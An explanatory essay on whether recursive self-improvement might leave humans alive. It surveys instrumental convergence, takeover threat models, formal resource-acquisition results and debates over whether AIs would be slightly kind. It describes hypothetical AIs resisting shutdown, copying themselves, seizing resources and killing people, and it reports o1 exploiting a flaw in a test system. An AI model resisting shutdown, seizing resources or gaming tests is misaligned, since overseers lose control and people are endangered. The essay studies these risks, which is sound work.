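# Whether human survival could be a convergent outcome of recursive self-improvement

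## What it would mean for survival to be a convergent outcome

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a more capable AI system, which then builds one more capable still. The improved system at each step is the *successor*, whether it is a separate program or a modified version of its maker. Most writing on the subject is about how fast such a process would run and whether people could steer it. A less common question is whether the process might still tend to leave people alive if they can't steer it and nobody has managed to make the systems care about them.

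### From Good's "explosion" to company plans

In a 1959 lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and he advised giving them the aim of serving people. His better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. The usual word now is *superintelligence*, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at practically every cognitive task.

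Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But his famous remark that it would be the last invention people need ever make comes with the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell its makers how to control it. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the condition in full.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive self-improvement can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code. The paper calls the process "autonomous" only when AI systems do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing the improvements, with limited human direction. Some companies apply the phrase "recursive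 self-improvement" to any AI contribution to improving a model, and others only to full autonomy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The autonomous version is the one that matters for survival, because people who direct every step can still stop the process.

After half a century as a theory, recursive self-improvement had become a business plan by 2026. A startup named Recursive raised $650 million on the claim that self-improving AI is the "fastest path to superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects current progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, Kumari writes in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI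 self-improvement, and it is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has deployed outside the company, according to the announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

None of this amounts to the autonomous process. The Los Angeles Times also reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development, but humans supervise that work. OpenAI wrote that the fully autonomous kind "is not happening today", in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, and it concedes that it does not know how to get there safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Commercial interests are another reason for caution about the whole subject. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, counts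 the intelligence explosion among the promises of the AI boom, and wrote in the week when Anthropic was to go public. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) raises a more technical doubt. It predicts that major improvements that need new ideas will remain human work for the foreseeable future, and regards improving components under human direction as a radically different achievement from a process that sustains itself. If that is right, the question of survival will stay hypothetical for a long time, though it will be no easier to answer.

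### How far the process might go

People who discuss the outcome of recursive self-improvement often have different futures in mind. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer noticed this in October 2026 at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where his working group had to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One participant proposal was to repair cyber vulnerabilities first, and another was to ensure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) attributes the differences between the proposals to three levels of outcome that participants were imagining, leaving aside the possibility that the process fizzles out.

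At the lowest level, the result is a "supercharged" version of today's AI. It breaks into computer systems and proves theorems far more easily, but it affects the physical world only through existing interfaces. At the middle level, AI acts in the physical world on its own. It runs robot factories, builds new ones, and perhaps launches probes, but it still reasons in terms that people can understand. There may be several such AIs. At the highest level, people see the world changing around them but can no longer follow the AI's thinking or understand what is happening. Even an AI that wanted their opinion could not get a useful one. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

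Some people argue that the highest level is impossible because human intelligence is universal, able to understand anything eventually, if sometimes slowly. Conitzer doubts that it is universal. He imagines an alien with poor intuition for mechanics that could calculate the result of any experiment but would never think of the wheel. Others expect much less change. Conitzer cites a post for Anthropic by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who write that recursive improvement alone would not immediately change how industry produces things or how societies organise themselves. This hardly fits the highest level, and may not fit even the middle one. Conitzer does not know how one would argue for one level over another, and he is unsure whether anyone has thought much about it.

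The choice of level affects which arguments for survival are useful. An AI confined to computers needs people to supply its electricity and chips, so it has an obvious reason to keep them alive. Once AI runs the factories, that reason weakens or disappears. And if its concepts are beyond human understanding, any argument of the form "a sufficiently intelligent AI would conclude that..." becomes shaky, because people are predicting the conclusions of a mind they cannot follow.

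### Three routes to the same result

A *convergent outcome* is a result reached from many different starting goals or designs, without anyone having to build it in. For example, squid and vertebrates both have camera-like eyes, though their common ancestor had none. Human survival would be convergent if AIs with very different aims, from different companies and different training methods, mostly ended up leaving people alive. Even if this tendency held nine times in ten, which would make survival strongly convergent, our one Earth would still face a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

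One way human survival could be a convergent outcome is if an AI with almost any goal would have reason to keep humans alive. Suppose that one AI's goal is to prove theorems and another's is to make paperclips, and that both draw power from a grid that only human engineers can keep running. Both would have reason to keep the engineers alive, even if neither cared about them.

*Selection of whatever spreads* can produce a common result without any reasoning. Bacteria in a hospital become resistant to antibiotics without aiming to, because the susceptible ones die. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) similarly describes AI models as replicating through deployment, varying through training and competing for computing resources, so that those whose behaviour helps them replicate become more common whether or not they intend to. If companies copy the models that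 serve people well, helpful models will become common, but so may models that only seem helpful. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which genuine usefulness and deception both increase AIs' reproductive success, and the AIs evolve both.

*Reflection* is the most ambitious route. Some philosophers think that any mind that reflected long and well enough would see that it is wrong to kill people, whatever it wanted at the outset. They think ethics resembles mathematics, in which people can reach the same result from different starting points, as Newton and Leibniz did when they independently worked out the calculus.

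Each of these can fail. An AI's reason to keep humans alive can disappear when circumstances change, for instance when robots can run the power grid without them. Selection needs variation and competition, and a single AI that has beaten its rivals and makes exact copies of itself provides neither. Reflection protects people only if an AI that recognises a moral truth also acts on it.

Convergence does not by itself favour humans. The best-known convergence claim about AI suggests conflict with them, and any argument for survival has to accommodate or dispute the three ideas it draws on.

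*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals, the things they want for their own sake, have reason to pursue the same means. The theorem-prover and the paperclip-maker share no final goal, but both would do better with more computers and both would achieve nothing if switched off. Lo and Zhao credit Steve Omohundro with arguing in 2008 that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems may develop incentives to preserve themselves and acquire resources. These incentives are a danger to people, who hold resources and can reach off-switches. The thesis concerns what an agent has reason to do, other things being equal, but not how the agent will do it. An AI might buy what it needs if buying takes fewer resources than seizing. Some arguments for human survival start from the same thesis and try to show that living humans are themselves a useful means.

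The *orthogonality thesis*, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could, for example, devote itself to counting grains of sand. If the thesis is true, we can't conclude that an AI will be kinder than us just because it is far more intelligent. But the thesis is about which combinations are possible, and it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely. AIs that companies train on human writing may well end up with some goals far more often than others. The thesis does conflict with the idea that every sufficiently intelligent mind would, on reflection, arrive at the same moral values and act on them. Someone who accepts the thesis therefore needs one of the other routes, or some fact about how people actually build AI, to argue that human survival is a convergent outcome.

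*Goal preservation* is an agent's reason to keep its present goals, since it would no longer pursue them if they changed. A father who loves his children would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to them, even if it also made him happy. In recursive self-improvement, the same reason extends to successors, so an AI that aims to prove theorems has reason to build a successor that does too. That would give the earliest systems extraordinary influence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, arguing that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could determine most of what happens afterwards. Successors would inherit its indifference to people, or its concern for them, even if that concern were slight. But an AI with reason to preserve its goals may still be unable to, because it may know no better than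 its own developers did how to give another system the right goals.

### What counts as survival

Humans could survive in futures that few people would value equally. In the best of these, humans *flourish*, meaning that they live well and still decide their own future. *Disempowerment* means that they survive, perhaps in comfort, but no longer control their future. This could follow a *takeover*, in which misaligned AIs (those with goals that conflict with what their developers intended) gain effectively all power without human consent. It could also happen gradually, as people hand over one decision after another. Not everyone regards disempowerment as a loss. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the opinion that AI will colonise the galaxy, that humans will have no big role there, and that they should be proud of the process anyway.

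*Life in a shelter* is a narrower form of survival, in which the AIs keep some people in an enclosed habitat and use the rest of the planet for something else. An *industrial expansion* is the rapid AI-run growth of factories, power plants and computers up to large-scale use of the Earth and the Sun. It could ruin the open surface for humans, so a shelter might be the only way to keep anyone alive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes the writer Holden Karnofsky, who warned that AI could defeat all of humanity. He meant that it could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and people would still be alive in the last two cases.

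Humans might also exist as *uploaded minds*, computer emulations of their brains, with no living bodies left. Whether this is survival depends on whether an emulation is conscious and whether it is the same person. Conitzer touches on the consciousness of simulated humans in a footnote, and adds that completely faithful simulation is not feasible now and may not be feasible for future AI either. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records the hope that AI-led missions could carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule. This is the loosest sense "survival" could have, because the capsule would preserve something of humanity but contain no living people.

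In *survival of the transition only*, people live through the takeover, perhaps because the AIs still need workers, but die years later when that need has passed. A sound argument that people would survive the first months after a takeover therefore doesn't show that they would survive the following century.

The number of survivors also matters. A shelter for ten thousand people would prevent extinction even if the other eight billion died. An argument that AIs would want to keep *some* humans is therefore little reason for most people to expect to survive.

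### The test, and Butler's conjecture

Survival in any of these forms is convergent only if the argument for it applies to an AI that nobody made to care about people, and still applies after many rounds of improvement. Good's 1959 advice does not meet the first requirement, and was never meant to. Machines with the aim of serving people might well keep them alive, but that would be a result of their design, and the question is what happens when the design fails. The second requirement is probably harder to meet, because each round can change an AI's abilities, its circumstances and possibly its goals.

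In one very early argument for human survival, people survive but lose their supremacy over the Earth. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people were creating their own successors. He expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler thought this might suit them, since they would continue to exist and even improve, and would probably be better off domesticated than in their present wild state. He argued that the machines would treat people kindly because they would need human hands to feed and repair them, build their young, and turn their dead into new machines.

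This is a convergence argument because it gives a reason that holds for almost any goal and does not depend on benevolence. A machine needs fuel and repair whatever its purpose, so Butler's conjecture easily meets the first requirement. His comparison with livestock is less comforting than he suggested. He insisted that eating meat had added far more to animals' happiness than it had taken away, but that may not be true from the animals' point of view. Draught horses also became far rarer in the twentieth century, after tractors and lorries took over their work.

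Butler saw the larger difficulty himself. He wrote that machines depended entirely on people to reproduce, but only until they developed their own "reproductive organs". He granted that this might eventually happen, since people wanted it and machines were already helping to make machines, but he thought it was a very long way off. Recursive self-improvement is a large step towards it, and robot factories would complete it. Lo and Zhao, who build a formal model to test Butler's sentence about kindness, also expect the protection that comes from this dependence to weaken as AI learns to maintain and copy itself with less human help. Butler did not rely on that protection either, and his letter ends by calling on people to destroy every machine while they still could.

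## The case that humans die by default

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly for as long as they needed human labor. The usual argument for extinction begins when that need ends. An AI that doesn't care about people still has some goal, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy. People need matter and energy to live, and they could also build a competing AI. So the AI takes what it can use and people die, quite possibly without the AI having intended to kill them.

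### Why a self-improving AI would want more

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called the incentives behind instrumental convergence "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, unless somebody deliberately counteracted them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot built only to play chess. Even though nobody gave it a desire for power, the robot will resist anyone who tries to unplug it and will try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, because all these things help it to play chess.

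Self-improvement is central to Omohundro's version of the argument. He points out that an improvement to an AI's own software benefits the AI for its entire future, so it has a strong reason to look for such changes. But an accidental change to its goals would last too, so to preserve them, the AI has reason to study itself and state its goals clearly before it edits anything.

It also has reason to remove its own inconsistencies. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and fuel. Competitors and natural selection create pressure to fix only the inconsistencies that somebody is exploiting, whereas an AI that can inspect its own design can look for all of them. Omohundro thinks this process leads to the rational agent of economics, which has a *utility function* (a rule that gives every outcome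 a score) and picks the action with the highest expected score. If he is right, each successor is likely to pursue the goals it inherits more consistently than the last.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an AI with modest aims might not stop acquiring resources once it had enough to meet them. Better technology creates new uses for matter, such as more computers, backup systems and defences, and makes matter easier to obtain, so each round of self-improvement makes expansion more worthwhile. Once an AI can build a space probe that copies itself, a single successful launch could eventually give it the resources of a large part of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use those resources to plan and to guard the planet better. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use them to keep checking that it really had 32, as long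 as it had nothing better to do with them.

Bostrom qualifies this by saying that expansion may not be worthwhile for an AI that has poor technology or whose rivals have already claimed everything within reach. He also says nobody fully understands how an AI would reason if it suspected that other superintelligences existed.

### How people come to be in the way

Bostrom makes the human part of the argument in one sentence of a footnote, writing that people might be threats and certainly are physical resources. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), develops both points in *But why would the AI kill us?*

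The biosphere contains energy that an AI could extract by burning it. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hasn't redone for years, that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. This is very little compared with what the rest of the universe offers, but Soares argues that the AI can mine asteroids as well, so the biosphere is worth using if it holds more energy than it takes to extract. The AI might also kill everyone without burning the biosphere, by building a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, and leaving the Earth to freeze.

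Humans could be a threat because people who have just built one superintelligence may be able to build another, which might be able to challenge the first even if humans could not. Soares thinks that killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop every attempt. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that the AI does not control when a rival might appear, so a young AI might have to act before it is ready. Recursive self-improvement makes the problem more urgent because a rival that starts out weak could become strong. Several AIs that had agreed to share the universe would have the same reason to stop humans from building another.

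The threat humans pose is probably a better reason for a weak AI to kill them than for a strong one. A commenter on Soares's post points out that even several superintelligent guards for every human would use a tiny share of a superintelligent civilisation's resources.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, also replying to Soares, finds a different cause of death more plausible than the Dyson sphere. He expects rapid industrialisation to wreck the climate as a by-product. This requires much less of the AI than enclosing the Sun and could happen much sooner. Factories, power plants and computers would only have to multiply without anyone limiting their effect on the air and the temperature. Self-improvement would make that growth very fast. Christiano thinks that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AIs only slightly. But a delay of a few days could decide a war between AIs, and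 he considers such a conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

### A formal version

Some people have argued that a powerful AI would ignore humanity. The physicist Frank Tipler, for example, asserted in 2015 that resources are too abundant for it to bother with us. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to show what would have to be true for him to be right.

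Their universe consists of *n* regions. At each time step every region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ, and the agent chooses an action for each region. The agent has a pool of resources that it divides among the regions, and what it allocates to a region determines which actions it can take there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. A resource is anything that makes more actions possible, so a technology counts as well as a tonne of iron. When the agent stops, it scores the final state of the universe by adding up a value for each region:

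U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

From all the strategies that its resources allow, it chooses one with the highest possible score.

The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it values every state of that region equally. Suppose people live in region *h* and the agent is indifferent to *h*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a *cheap lunch* as a plan for a region that eventually recovers any resources it uses and at some point yields new ones. Their example is building solar panels, which takes energy that the panels later replace.

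Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach across all the other regions without taking anything from *h*. The paper's main theorem is that if a cheap lunch in *h* would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that scores higher than *u*, then every optimal strategy includes some resource-producing action in *h*. The proof is that the agent can combine the cheap lunch with the better plan, losing nothing in *h*, where it values all states equally, and gaining elsewhere. A strategy that takes nothing from *h* therefore can't be optimal.

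For example, suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips in the asteroid belt. It can make a million from local metal, or a million and one if it also fetches some iron from Earth with no lasting loss of resources. Its best plan includes the iron however rich the asteroid belt is, which answers Tipler's argument.

The agent leaves a region alone if getting the resources would use up more than they are worth, or if it cares enough about the region to forgo them. A further theorem shows that the agent still takes the resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than the difference in value, for the agent, between the region's best and worst states. An AI that valued the Earth's condition at no more than half a paperclip would fetch the iron anyway, while one that valued it at two paperclips might not. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that stripping the Earth would use more resources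 than it yielded. They cite an estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter.

They also give a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which a region isn't necessarily safe even if the agent cares about it. Each region is a string of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible, though it may value some regions more than others. It can burn a bit, destroying it to get one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit. If the agent is indifferent to *h*, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, it burns every bit in *h* or all but one. If it cares about *h*, it turns some of the bits there into 1s and burns almost all the others. In both cases, inhabitants who liked their particular mixture of 0s and 1s lose it.

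The theorem is weaker than this example suggests. It implies only that the AI takes at least one resource-producing action in the region, so an AI that put some solar panels in the Sahara and left eight billion people in peace would satisfy it. One could argue that the AI takes everything by dividing the Earth into many small regions and applying the theorem to each, but this works only if each region is worth the resources needed to take it. The rules of the Bit Universe make this true, but on the real Earth it is an assumption, though perhaps a reasonable one for a very advanced AI.

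The model also assumes an agent that always finds the best strategy, as if it knew all of physics. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems must rely on approximations, so the model describes what an AI would do if it could work out the best strategy. And because the agent is outside the universe it acts on, the model can represent self-improvement only crudely, for example as a resource that lets the agent act more often.

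### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

In the model, an indifferent agent takes even a very small gain. Yudkowsky tried to make this intuitive in a Twitter thread that became MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*. He was answering the claim that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He attributes this claim to "e/accs", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

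If AIs enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, they would have to leave a hole for the Earth's sunlight to keep the Earth alive. The Earth presents a disc of area π*r*² to the Sun, where *r* is the Earth's radius, about 6.4 million metres. At the Earth's distance *d*, about 150 billion metres, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The Earth's share is therefore *r*²/(4*d*²), about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares the AIs to the French luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault, who does not send people $77 just because he can afford to. That sum is about the same share of Arnault's wealth, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion.

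The fact that $77 is a trivial sum to Arnault would matter only if he had some reason to spend it. If he bought a $77 cookie, his wanting it would explain the purchase much better than his wealth would. If he spent money at random, he would still be unlikely to pay for any particular thing, because at $77 each he would run out of money before he had bought three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that. An AI with no interest in the Earth is in the same position. However little it would lose by leaving the hole, its goals give it no reason to do so.

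The calculation also shows that a little concern for people, if the AI had any, might be enough for it to keep them alive. Yudkowsky accepts that the outcome depends entirely on whether the AI wants to do so. Keeping everyone alive would take only a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, because a human body runs on about 100 watts and the whole of humanity on about 800 gigawatts.

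Yudkowsky also answers the objection that an AI might be content with a few gigawatts and never build a Dyson sphere. His simplest reply is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. He also cites a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and made it print the answer. Yudkowsky thinks training AIs on hard problems produces this kind of tenacity. But o1's task had a definite end, so its persistence is only weak evidence that future AIs will have goals with no definite end.

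His more technical reply is that an AI satisfied with any good-enough result might still build a successor that works as hard as possible, because that may be an easy way to get such a result. It could also rewrite its own code with the same effect. If so, moderation in early systems gives little protection, because one careless step in a long series of improvements could remove it.

### Indifference is a premise

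Soares's argument covers only an AI that is *truly* indifferent to humanity. He acknowledges in the comments that this does not establish that AI will probably kill everyone, which would also require showing that AIs are unlikely to care about people at all. Soares believes this too, and thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it the right goals altogether, but he doesn't argue for this in any depth in the post. The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish it either, because it shows only that an indifferent superintelligence is possible.

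### Would random goals really converge?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts even the much safer-looking premise that more resources serve nearly any goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him reach his goals, but he won't try to earn it because he values the time it would take at least as much as the money. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, likewise finds that Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence contains a claim about usefulness and a claim about pursuit inferred from it. A natural reply is that a superintelligence could get resources with very little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so the reply already assumes something about the AI's desires.

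To test the thesis itself, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. Each possible world, meaning a complete way that things might turn out, gets a number for how much she wants it. The numbers are drawn independently, with the same average for every world, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. He then asks what Sia would choose if she were perfectly rational.

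If an agent with random desires has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, even when one of them is taking humanity's atoms. With three or more options, some biases appear, but each option still has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, where *n* is the number of options. For three options, that minimum is 25%.

One bias is towards acts that *leave less to chance*. An act that might lead to any of a hundred worlds has an expected value close to the average, because the good and bad results largely cancel out. An act with one certain result can be very good or very bad, so it is more often the best choice. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's example with three acts, their chances of being the best choice are 38%, 33% and 29%. He also sees no reason to think that acquiring resources leaves less to chance than other acts, and improving one's own intelligence may well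 leave more to chance.

Sia also tends towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being the one she wants most, so she will probably wait. This bias does not amount to a reason to stay alive, even though it looks like a reason to seek power. If surviving a round of Russian roulette gives her another choice, while refusing to play ends the game, the bias makes her more likely to play.

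Finally, Sia tends to *keep her desires*. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will choose *a*. She keeps her desires in two of the three possible results, so if all three have the same distribution of values, she keeps them two times in three. Gallow finds this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

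Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe weakly at best. This is partly a judgement, because the preference for more choices can be strong. Sia waits for the second prize nine times in ten, and control of a planet would open up far more than ten options. But plans for gaining that much control leave a lot to chance, which counts against them. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a case like this.

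Defenders of the default argument are likely to object to the random desires. Under Gallow's assumptions, Sia's love for a world with a million paperclips doesn't make her any more likely to like a world with a million and one. Few things we would call goals work like that. An agent that wants to cure cancer or make money values similar outcomes similarly, and more resources usually help it reach the outcomes it values most. Sia's desires are closer to noise, so it isn't surprising that they don't consistently lead her to seek iron. Companies also train AIs to finish difficult tasks, so they are unlikely to produce one like her.

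I think this reply largely succeeds, but it changes the argument.

It replaces "nearly any goal" with "nearly any goal that developers are likely to produce", and identifying those goals requires evidence about training. Gallow himself named his choice of probabilities as the assumption to challenge, and asked which distribution his critics would use instead. A realistic distribution would make ambitious goals that take a lot of resources more common than in his model. It might also make some concern for people more common, since AIs learn from human writing and people judge their outputs.

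## The case that a little concern for humans is enough

Soares's argument for extinction covers only an AI that doesn't care about people at all. Christiano, the researcher Carl Shulman and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research doubt that real AIs would be that indifferent. They think that training on human data may well give an AI at least a very weak preference for human survival, and that this could be enough because sparing humans would take such a small share of a superintelligence's resources. Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and Greenblatt expects a takeover to make the long-run future much worse even if everyone lives.

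### What it would cost to spare people

Yudkowsky's figure for the sunlight that reaches Earth, about one part in 2.2 billion, is a share of the Sun's output alone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt instead compares what AIs would lose by sparing people with everything they could ever use. The main loss would come from a delay to their industrial expansion, which Greenblatt thinks would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

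Even a short delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. About 4 billion galaxies are still reachable, according to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay arguing that humanity will probably survive but lose control of its future. Greenblatt estimates that the delay would lose the AIs well under a billionth of their eventual resources, or fewer than four of those galaxies.

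Preserving the Earth's environment would take the most resources of any way to keep humans alive, though Greenblatt thinks even this would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people alive in a shelter would take less, and keeping them only as uploaded minds might take a trillionth or less. An AI with an extremely weak preference for human survival might therefore choose shelters or uploading.

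In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano similarly guessed that killing humans would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong version of Yudkowsky's sunlight essay, notes that Shulman agreed with almost all of Christiano's reply.

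Yudkowsky asks in MIRI's version why the size of the solar system should matter if developers can make an AI care about people. Christiano's figures suggest that it matters because an AI with more resources needs to devote a smaller share of them to humans, so weaker concern can be enough.

Other commenters on LessWrong dispute the comparison with Bernard Arnault. One estimates that he has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who predicted from his wealth that he would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Another proposes an analogy they find closer to the human situation. You own a company that earns $77 a year, and Arnault seizes it and builds it into his fortune. You then ask him for $77 a year so that you don't starve. That request is easier to grant than a stranger's, because you are asking to keep something you already had.

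A third commenter doubts that a late product of recursive self-improvement would see humans as special. He imagines people begging GPT-100 to spare the Earth. It replies that humans are one of its very many predecessors, and that if it gave them an Earth, all the GPT-99s would want one too. Someone answers that humans are unusual among those predecessors because they started the process, but this difference would matter only to an AI that cared who started it.

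### Where the concern would come from

Christiano argued for such a concern in exchanges with Soares and with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* reprints most of these exchanges. By "kindness" Christiano means helping existing weaker agents get what they want, and he measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on this. He thinks humans are kind in this sense even to cows, because people kill cows for meat but wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily small gain. He estimates that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of weak agents.

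Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on humans. He estimates that humans, the only minds of comparable intelligence anyone has observed, are more than a million times kinder than that, so he asks what makes them so unusual.

He expects other minds to be slightly kind because evolution and training both produce many messy preferences. The more varied these preferences are, the more likely it is that some small part of them is kind. There is also hardly any selection pressure against a preference that uses only a trillionth of an agent's resources.

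In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky argues that human kindness depended on many accidents. Early humans had to trade favours, could not keep exact track of debts and kinship, and used empathy to predict one another. *Niceness is unnatural* adds that people can often detect someone who only pretends to care, so genuine concern is useful in human society.

Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the long list. If ten things each made humans a little kinder, then kindness has many causes, and other minds will probably have some of these or similar ones. A single rare cause would have been better evidence that humans are exceptional. He also lists causes for AIs, which learn by imitating humans, many of whom are kind, and which benefit during training from being kind to people, or at least seeming so. He accepts that considerations like Yudkowsky's could lower the chance of a kind AI to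 about 50%, or somewhat less, but he regards a chance near zero as absurd.

Christiano finds one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives before humans were very intelligent, and if the same pressure had continued afterwards, it might eventually have removed their kindness. Developers, by contrast, keep training AIs as they become more intelligent. Christiano thinks this would remove kindness only if being kind made the AI perform worse in training, but he agrees that enough training under that condition would remove it. Recursive self-improvement could easily involve such training, for example if each AI selected its successor only for success at research.

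It is also unclear how training on human writing shapes a model's motives. One reply to Christiano's argument points out that a language model learns to reproduce the whole range of behaviour that people write about, from very kind to very cruel. Further training to be helpful and harmless makes the model's behaviour kinder, while training for other objectives could encourage it to seek power. According to another reply, today's models don't have preferences in the relevant sense, so their kind behaviour isn't evidence that they want to be kind.

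A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* objects that humans have a poor record with those weaker than themselves, citing indigenous peoples and extinct species. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that farm animals suffer because people profit from the process that harms them, and that species tend to die out when preserving them takes substantial resources. A mature superintelligence, it argues, would gain nothing from using humans and would need very few resources to protect them. It compares the superintelligence to people who discover a civilisation of intelligent octopuses and could preserve it with trivial effort and no danger, as most would probably want to do. This is a reasonable reply, but it assumes that the AI has inherited the motive that would lead people to spare the octopuses.

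### When a weak preference fails

Keeping humans alive is a small sacrifice for an AI only if it is patient. If a month's delay matters much more to it than losing one part in a million of what it wants, a small preference for human survival won't justify the delay. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI has less to gain from power it would get only later and is more likely to accept a deal with people now.

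Competition could also increase the resources an AI must give up to keep humans alive. An AI that pauses to protect people during an industrial race may lose a large part of its eventual share to its rivals, as in the wars between AIs that Christiano fears. If the race heats the planet enough to boil the oceans, humans will also need elaborate shelters, and an AI that devotes only a millionth or a billionth of its resources to kindness might not be able to provide them. In the LessWrong discussion, Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before the damage went that far.

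An AI that cares a little about humans might also never act on that concern. Human organisations are bad at fulfilling tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, because even a task that needs few resources takes attention and planning. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this, and considers such a failure plausible but unlikely.

A more basic difficulty is that even a tiny share of the universe is an enormous amount of matter. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one point for each living human it kills, gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself, and gains 10 for each star it gives to humans. By killing 8 billion people, it would lose as many points as it gains from using 8 million stars. The commenter suggests that this AI would spare everyone, since the solar system is worth far less to it than that, but would never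 give people a star of their own.

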